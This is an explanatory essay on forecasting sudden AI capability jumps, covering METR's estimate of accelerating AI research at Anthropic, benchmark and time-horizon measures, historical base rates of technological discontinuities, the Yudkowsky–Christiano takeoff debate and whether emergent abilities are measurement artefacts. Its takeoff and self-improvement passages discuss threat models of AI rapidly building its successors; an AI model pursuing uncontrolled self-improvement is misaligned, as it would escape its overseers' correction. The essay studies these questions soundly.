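# Forecasting sudden AI capability jumps from ambiguous early indicators

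## What counts as a sudden jump, and what counts as an early sign of one?

Artificial intelligence systems mostly improve along a steady trend, with each generation of models scoring somewhat higher on tests than the one before. Occasionally, a model or a series of models improves much more, or much faster, than the earlier trend implied. Such a gain is a capability jump. Forecasting a jump means using the partial results available beforehand to estimate how likely it is and when it will come. These forecasts matter to developers and governments because they build safeguards for the abilities they expect models to have.

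The question became a practical one in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Reactions split. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, who publish regular AI forecasts, called the speed-up "very unexpected". The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, and found it odd that so many others were. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors.)

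### Discontinuities, slope changes and plain surprises

People use the word "jump" for three different events. The first is a discontinuity, a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology, measures the size of a discontinuity in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, which would put it at 610 today. If a new device reaches 800, the extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as moderate and anything over a hundred as large.

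The size of a jump depends on the curve the analyst chooses to extend. Under the usual assumption that growth is linear or exponential, AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. There are no discontinuities if a hyperbola is fitted to the same data.

Progress can also change speed for good. That is a slope change, and it need not begin with a leap, though the two can come together: a new superconductor in 1987 was a 140-year discontinuity in the maximum superconducting temperature, and that family of materials also took the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. A step is a one-time gain after which the old rate resumes. An invented index that had been rising by 10 points a year shows the difference:

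| Year | Old trend continues | Step | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 | 160 | 180 |

After the step, the index stays one year ahead of the old trend, whereas after the slope change its lead grows from one year to two, then three. But in year 4 both columns show 140, so that score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Real scores are noisy, so telling them apart usually takes longer than it does in the table. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, raised this problem. thezvi conceded that, on public models alone, one could argue for a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thought the later internal models ruled this out.

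AI progress can surprise people even when it continues an existing trend. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he traces much of his error to early 2025, when he could not tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. This kind of surprise matters a good deal for judging forecasters, but it is not a capability jump, because the trend did not change.

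### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a percentage. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to 100%, because it is then too easy to separate them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Scores on one benchmark are also of little use for predicting scores on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reader in 2013 who might have used speech-recognition scores to guess those of 2015, but could not have known that reading-comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

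A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a language model's error on its training task, predicting the next piece of text, falls with more compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the error, C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit on smaller models. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the part of the error above the floor by about 11%. A developer can therefore estimate the next model's error fairly well before training it, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities the model will have at that error. OpenAI has published a related quantity, the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested it as a gauge of progress, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*.

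The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which is a slope change in the strict sense.

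Globaia, a third party that charts Epoch's data, puts the current best ECI score at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The page has no clear date, so the figure is approximate. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single release to score 140 points above the trend line. The entire rise since GPT-4 is 52 points, so no release in that period can be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. People who argue about jumps in AI are arguing about months of progress, or perhaps a year or two, and above all about the rate of progress.

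A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a large suite of mostly software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

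An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This is a lower bound from the spring, and stronger models have come out since. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and also open-ended ones that require judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful.

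The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another.

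### How a scale makes a jump, or hides one

Suppose one model scores 2% on a benchmark and its successor scores 4%, while on another benchmark the scores rise from 10% to 20%. The second gain is five times the first in percentage points, but the two are nearly the same size in log-odds, the scale used in the formula behind the ECI. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. The first gain is 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18, and the second is 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% is two percentage points, the same as from 2% to 4%, but only 0.20 in log-odds.

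This alone can produce an apparent jump. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale. If capability rises from 130 to 160 ECI points in steps of 5, the expected scores are about 4%, 10%, 25%, 48%, 72%, 88% and 96%. Someone who watched only the percentages would report a slow start, a sudden surge and then a plateau, even though capability rose by the same amount at each step. WeirdML, a test of odd machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the same models would take eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

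A large gain in capability can also barely show up on a benchmark. By the same formula, a rise in ECI from 100 to 120, which is well over a year's progress at the recent rate, would raise a model's expected ARC-AGI score from 0.007% to 0.5%. On a test of a hundred questions, both scores would most likely be zero.

The choice of scale can also make steady growth in time horizons look like a sudden jump. Epoch AI noted that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months. This growth is a straight line in ECI points, but in hours on an ordinary axis it is a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply. Even a logarithmic axis may mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty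 rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a model's horizon will seem to jump as it crosses the easier range.

Epoch treats the ECI as linear, so that 10 points should mean as much at 140 as at 100, but this linearity follows from the model Epoch fits. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark data may be good only for ranking, because they show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, "twice as fast" means nothing until somebody names the scale. The objection is fair, but a forecaster who states in advance which measure a prediction refers to can still be right or wrong about it.

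### Kinds of early indicator

An early indicator is something observable before a jump that might change its estimated probability or date. The cheapest indicators come from small models. A developer trains a few, plots their results against size and extends the line to a large model it has not yet trained. This method fails for emergent abilities, which are abilities on which smaller models all score near chance and larger ones score well above it. A finer score may still distinguish the small models. For example, a researcher can record the probability that the model gave to the right answer, or count the correct steps, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Other researchers look inside the model for structures that form during training before the test score changes. A change in a finer score or in the model's internal structure is a precursor if it comes before the ability.

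Most outsiders work from trends in benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons. These trends have long records, but they arrive late. For example, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR reported in November.

AI laboratories' use of their own systems is a newer kind of indicator. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the longer tasks improved more, by 1.28 against 1.05. These are a company's estimates of its own systems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a less impressive picture. It uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI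 handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete internally with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts projected. Both could be true, because an agent that succeeds half the time may be improving quickly and still be far from reliable.

Expert judgement is an indicator only to the extent that experts know something the charts do not show. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to 2027; the most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Treating both METR's finding and these revised forecasts as evidence would count METR's finding twice.

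### When the signs fail to warn

An indicator that gave no warning may have been an unpatterned signal, meaning that no method could have used the data to predict the jump better than the base rate does (how often jumps have occurred in comparable past cases). Or it may have been a hard-to-read signal, meaning that the data contained information about the jump but the usual measures failed to extract it. For example, successive models may all score zero on a test while their answers get closer to correct.

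Evidence is ambiguous if it fits the rival hypotheses about equally well even after competent analysis. The 12-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was ambiguous in this sense. It looked like an acceleration because it was double the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But a doubling every four months would have led to about 8.5 hours, which is within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded at the time that nobody could say whether the acceleration was real. Access to a company's internal evidence does not always resolve the ambiguity. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

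Evidence was misread if it clearly favoured one hypothesis at the time but people did not recognise this. Todd admits to a small case. He had not fully appreciated that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%, so he mistook early gains for slow progress. He says he had corrected both this mistake and his habit of forecasting midway between the two trends by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

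## How often does technology jump, and is AI more likely to?

Forecasters need to know how common jumps are to interpret an early indicator. If jumps almost never happen, even a striking indicator should leave the probability of a jump low. AI Impacts' investigation is the main attempt to count past jumps.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They completed 21 case studies, which yielded 38 trends they could trace through history, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They measured how many years ahead of the old trend each new record was, and called a discontinuity robust if they judged that trend regular enough for the record to fall clearly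 outside it.

As with the Royal Navy's warships, the result depends a lot on the curve used to extrapolate past progress. Land speed records contain no discontinuities of ten years or more if all past progress is modelled as a single straight line, but four (of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years) if it is modelled as several.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 63 separate events caused these discontinuities. Grace (2020), who co-wrote the investigation, classed ten of the events as large (over a hundred years) and robust, five as robust but smaller, and 48 as less certain.

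The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, and the second, in 1866, was another of 1,335 years. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but it's much less clear that they improved energy per dollar. Penicillin and optical fibre are also famous breakthroughs, but penicillin caused no ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and optical fibre caused none in telecommunications performance.

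### What base rate the cases support

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain a large and robust discontinuity. People suggested these cases because they looked abrupt, so 32% is not the chance that a randomly chosen technology has one. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound for similar trends, but notes that it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

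The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 8%. Of the 50 technologies it covers, 12 seemed to have big discontinuities. If a third of those held up under closer investigation, 4 of the 50 would have a large and robust one. A reply argued that even 8% may be too high, because AI Impacts counted cases only after several rounds of elimination.

Both percentages concern whether a trend jumped at any point, often over centuries, but a forecaster needs a rate. AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large and robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large and robust discontinuities. If AI systems set ten new records a year on some measure, 1.4% per record gives a 13% chance each year, more than a hundred times the 0.1% implied by the yearly average. The yearly average seems the better guide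 because many of the historical records stood for years or decades, which left more room for a big leap. AI companies release models so often that each one usually moves the record only a little.

### A ten-year jump in a field that doubles in months

AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in either of the two AI trends it checked. One was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The largest chess jump AI Impacts mentions, in 2007, was a little over five years.

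These results are weaker evidence than they seem. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest data with which to compare AlexNet. An error rate also can't fall below zero. If errors stood at 26% and had been falling by 3 points a year, a perfect system would arrive less than nine years early, so no system could produce a ten-year discontinuity on that scale. (AI Impacts did also check the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which don't have this problem.)

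On measures without a ceiling, a jump of ten years' progress is hard to achieve because the field already moves so fast. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A model that can do 16-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that can do tasks of about two million years. AI Impacts counts the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, as a discontinuity of about 500 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. The missile was about 35 times as fast as the Lockheed Constellation, a 1945 airliner. A 35-fold gain in time horizon would equal only about 20 months of progress.

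Measuring jumps in years is right for judging how badly a simple extrapolation would have failed, but it is less useful for preparing safeguards. A model that arrives a year early may have abilities its developer didn't plan to be ready for until the next year. This is a serious problem, even though AI Impacts would not count it. Because the investigation recorded only discontinuities of ten years or more, we can't use it to estimate how often technologies jump by one or two years, which is the base rate AI forecasters need.

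The history of slope changes may be more relevant. Besides the superconductors, AI Impacts describes three trends in which the rate of progress changed markedly. Growth in land speed records went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year shortly after the first jet-propelled car. Growth in flight airspeed records went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year with the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, though that plane's record was only a 19-year discontinuity. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts wasn't looking for slope changes, so these cases don't give a base rate either. But the near doubling that Epoch AI finds in 2024 is small compared with the increases in the two speed trends, which were eightfold or more.

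### The case for a threshold

AI could be more prone to sudden jumps than the historical rate suggests. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed eleven arguments that it is. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) None of them persuaded the reviewers to expect a large discontinuity beyond what they called an "extremely low base rate". At the time, they had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. The later total of 63 events, even though it comes from selected cases, suggests that their base rate was somewhat too low.

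The best-known version of this dispute is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It grew out of a 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the post in writing, section by section.

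Yudkowsky argues that even if the inputs to AI improve smoothly, their effects can be abrupt. His standard example is a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is 0.999, but if k is 1.001 it grows until something stops it. The physics is the same in both cases, and the pile of uranium is almost the same.

Below the threshold for a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, one neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting the first. This is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Someone who looked only for useful power would see almost nothing until the end. But measuring the length of the chains would show them growing tenfold each time the gap between k and 1 shrank tenfold, which is enough to work out roughly where the threshold lay. So a threshold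 of this kind gives a warning signal that is hard to read but follows a pattern.

The obvious candidate for an equivalent of k in AI research is self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Christiano suggested watching for the point at which people and AI together make progress twice as fast as before. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That is close to Christiano's threshold, but it covers one company, and he meant the whole field. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure real AI progress, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph.

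AI Impacts objects to the self-improvement argument on the grounds that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Christiano accepts the loop but expects it to start gradually, since AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. He still imagined rapid acceleration, with AI doubling the speed of research, then doubling it again after six months and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would total less than twelve months, however many doublings there were. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the early doublings will be visible, and whether they will take months or days.

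A threshold might also come from a missing component. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that today's systems may lack something such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Once a laboratory adds the last missing component, the abilities that depended on it could appear together. AI Impacts responded to the related idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm by noting that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Christiano expects that individual AI projects will often go from failing to working once someone finds the right trick, but he thinks the leading systems already include most of the easy tricks.

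### Humans and chimpanzees

The strongest piece of evidence for a threshold is our own species. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans have been to the moon. If Anyone Builds It treats this as a sign that a moderate increase in scale can push a mind past a threshold. That ratio is hard to apply to AI, because language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, which is five successive fourfold increases. If there is such a threshold, size alone doesn't show where it is, as the supplement acknowledges.

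Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so usefulness could change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are aiming directly at usefulness and will take each improvement as soon as it is available, which should make progress smoother.

He also argued that there is a limit to how much the comparison can shift a forecaster's opinion. The limit depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a jump is coming divided by its probability if none is. Suppose that, if intelligence is an ordinary technology and no jump is coming, evolution's different aims would still have produced the gap between humans and chimpanzees with probability p. Then the gap can multiply the odds of a jump by at most 1/p. A forecaster who began with a 10% probability of a jump could rise to at most 18% if p is 50%, or 69% if p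 is 5%.

The crux is p, which Yudkowsky thinks is low. He thinks theories that explain away the few contrary cases often deserve little credence. He also thinks Christiano's explanation misses the remarkable fact that selection for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could later build nuclear plants. Whatever evolution selected for, a small change in design brought a very large number of abilities at once, so such designs exist. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply and ends with only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

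Another explanation of the gap is that humans can pass on what they learn. In most species, as Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whatever an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. AI Impacts likewise suspects that human success owes more to groups and language than to individual brains. If this is right, the comparison is much weaker evidence for a jump in AI, because AI systems learn from human writing and have had access to our accumulated knowledge from the start. I find it hard to put p below 20% with this explanation available, but reasonable people could.

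### The case for continuous progress

Christiano's positive argument is that if a slightly better system would be enormously valuable, investors will pay to get it sooner, and will keep paying until the remaining opportunities are expensive. AI Impacts illustrates this with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would pay nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the value a buyer gets for each dollar would not. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they brought a huge gain in explosive power per unit of weight but no clear gain per dollar.

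AI Impacts' trends give the argument some support. The researchers separated features from performance measures. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is good to have but far from the whole purpose of a product. A performance measure, such as cotton ginned per person per day, comes closer to that purpose.

| Kind of trend | Trends | With a discontinuity of 10 years or more | With one of 100 years or more |
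|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were much less common in performance than in product features. However, there are only six performance trends, and the 38 trends are not independent, since four of them concern the heights of tall structures. The table still suggests that a single narrow benchmark is more likely to jump than a broad measure of usefulness.

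Yudkowsky objects that important inventions often come from areas where few people are investing. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all research on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. Heavy investment in AI as a whole would therefore not prevent a jump if the decisive method came from a neglected area. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, as an example, because no other medium-sized team with comparable computing power was trying to build such a system.

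Christiano agreed about the cause but thought the jump was smaller. He said that individual programmers had set the records in Go before AlphaGo, so the arrival of a large laboratory naturally produced a jump, and even then it was worth only a few years of progress. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion a week later, Christiano still said that Yudkowsky overestimated AlphaGo. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

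The two therefore agree more about early warning than their tone suggests. Both expect jumps in areas where investment is low or rises suddenly, but they disagree about whether the most powerful AI will come from such an area.

### What each side expects to see first

"Takeoff speeds" defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo looked for past exceptions to the same pattern, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The earlier one seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, but the records for it are sparse.

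*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a flaw in the test. AI can improve smoothly and still have little effect on total output until late. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units, and AI adds 1 unit at first and doubles its contribution every year. Total output grows by 1% in the first year, 7% in the fourth and 56% in the eighth, and the economy passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Now suppose AI's contribution doubles every four months. When the first one-year doubling begins, output is only 17% above the original 100. No four-year doubling has come first, so the test classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's contribution grew at a steady exponential rate throughout.

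Other observations could come sooner. These are the positions that the two took in 2021:

| Observation before the most powerful AI | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants that improve steadily | Expected | Possible, as are stagnation and a sudden leap |
| Trillions of dollars invested in AI research | Expected | "pretty darn prohibited" |
| World output growing by 10% in a year | Very likely | Hard to achieve, but possible |
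| A leap from no value to huge value in a crowded field | Surprising | Possible, but not required |

Steady improvement is by far the easiest of these to observe, but it is also the least informative. If it had a probability of 90% on Christiano's view and 70% on Yudkowsky's (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 0.78, and a forecaster who gave a jump a 20% chance should lower this only to 16%. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that METR's time horizons have roughly followed an exponential curve, but does not treat this as reassuring.

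This frustrated Christiano. He said that if Yudkowsky's view made no distinctive predictions, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit when AI surprised people. That seems fair to me as a complaint about claiming credit, since both men had looked at the years from 2015 to 2020 and each thought they supported his own view. But a hypothesis can be true without offering early tests, as it would be if it involved a threshold that nobody knows how to locate. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, draws a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years.

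Yudkowsky did describe one sign a forecaster could look for. Christiano had asked whether scaling curves would look different as AI approached the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks, but might improve much faster with scale on tasks that few people were paying attention to. Forecasters would miss this if they tracked only popular benchmarks, but they should be able to see it if they tested models of several sizes on a wide range of neglected tasks and compared how steeply the scores rose.

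## Are abrupt abilities in language models real, an effect of measurement, or chance?

Comparing models of several sizes gives no warning of a sudden jump if all the smaller ones score close to zero. By 2022 researchers had recorded this pattern on dozens of tasks. Since then they have argued about whether something abrupt occurs inside the models, whether the scoring makes gradual progress look abrupt, or whether some training runs do better by chance.

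### A flat line, then a leap

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of these abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In their graphs of score against model size, scores stay flat near chance and then rise steeply as models get larger.

Arithmetic was a prominent example of an ability that seemed to appear abruptly. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. In two-digit addition the largest version scored 100%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. These models are obsolete, but the question of whether such jumps are real still comes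 up for any test on which today's models score zero.

The size at which an ability appeared also varied between families of models. On a benchmark of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, whereas Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A forecaster who applied one family's threshold to another could therefore misjudge the required size by a factor of five.

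People also read too much into a lack of improvement as models grow. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's largest PaLM model later scored above chance using about eight times as much compute, without any of the major design changes OpenAI's researchers had proposed.

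### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models improve gradually and that the choice of score makes the improvement look abrupt. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all L tokens are right is then p^L, so if the scoring rule accepts only a perfect answer, a 40-token answer is marked correct with probability p^40.

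| Chance that each token is right | Expected errors in 40 tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

Between the first two rows, the model's errors fall by half, but the share of perfect answers rises by only 1.5 percentage points. That share rises by 54 points between the last two rows, where the model makes 1.6 fewer errors per answer. Someone who saw only the last column would report an emergent ability.

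This also explains how a smooth scaling law can coexist with a sudden leap in scores. Suppose a model's error per token, the negative logarithm of the probability p it assigns to the right token, falls with its number of parameters N as (c/N)^a, where c and a are constants. Then p = e^(−(c/N)^a), and if errors are independent, the share of perfect answers of L tokens is roughly e^(−L(c/N)^a). When L is large, this share stays near zero and then rises sharply when plotted against the logarithm of N. The independence assumption is false, as the paper notes, but the curves look much like the published ones.

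Small tests make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time would produce one perfect 40-token answer in about 7,500 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero 99% of the time. Even at 90% per token, it would score zero on almost a quarter of such tests. Schaeffer and colleagues could also query GPT-3 in only four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without data in that 26-fold gap, a gradual climb looks the same as a sudden leap.

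To test the argument, they had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model produced perfect answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies.

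Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The remaining cases appeared under two other metrics, so this doesn't mean that 8% of the leaps remained under a finer score. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the leaps did not appear under most of the other metrics, which makes the 92% more striking than it would be if most tasks were scored only with those two.

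"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also directly tests the effect of changing the metric for LaMDA. The leaps disappeared when the multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. The paper also warns that BIG-Bench offers a huge number of places to look for a leap. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at about a million), and a few would probably look abrupt by chance.

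Finally, the researchers deliberately created leaps in image models. They had small networks compress and rebuild pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as rebuilt only if the error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a leap, but not that metrics created every leap in language models.

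### What the choice of metric leaves unexplained

Schaeffer described the result more strongly in an interview than in the paper. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The paper claims only that some published emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and states that language models may have real ones. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

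Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of the objection. They measured the models' underlying error on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply, which is that multiple-choice grading has a threshold too. Wei and colleagues also found that the falling error did not let them predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply, and that point still stands.

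The GPT-3 addition scores show roughly how much the metric can explain. The sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four digits. If a model got each of four digits right independently, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to digit accuracies of under 32%, 53% and 95%. Measured by digit accuracy, the smaller models no longer look incapable, but the largest model still looks far better than the next largest.

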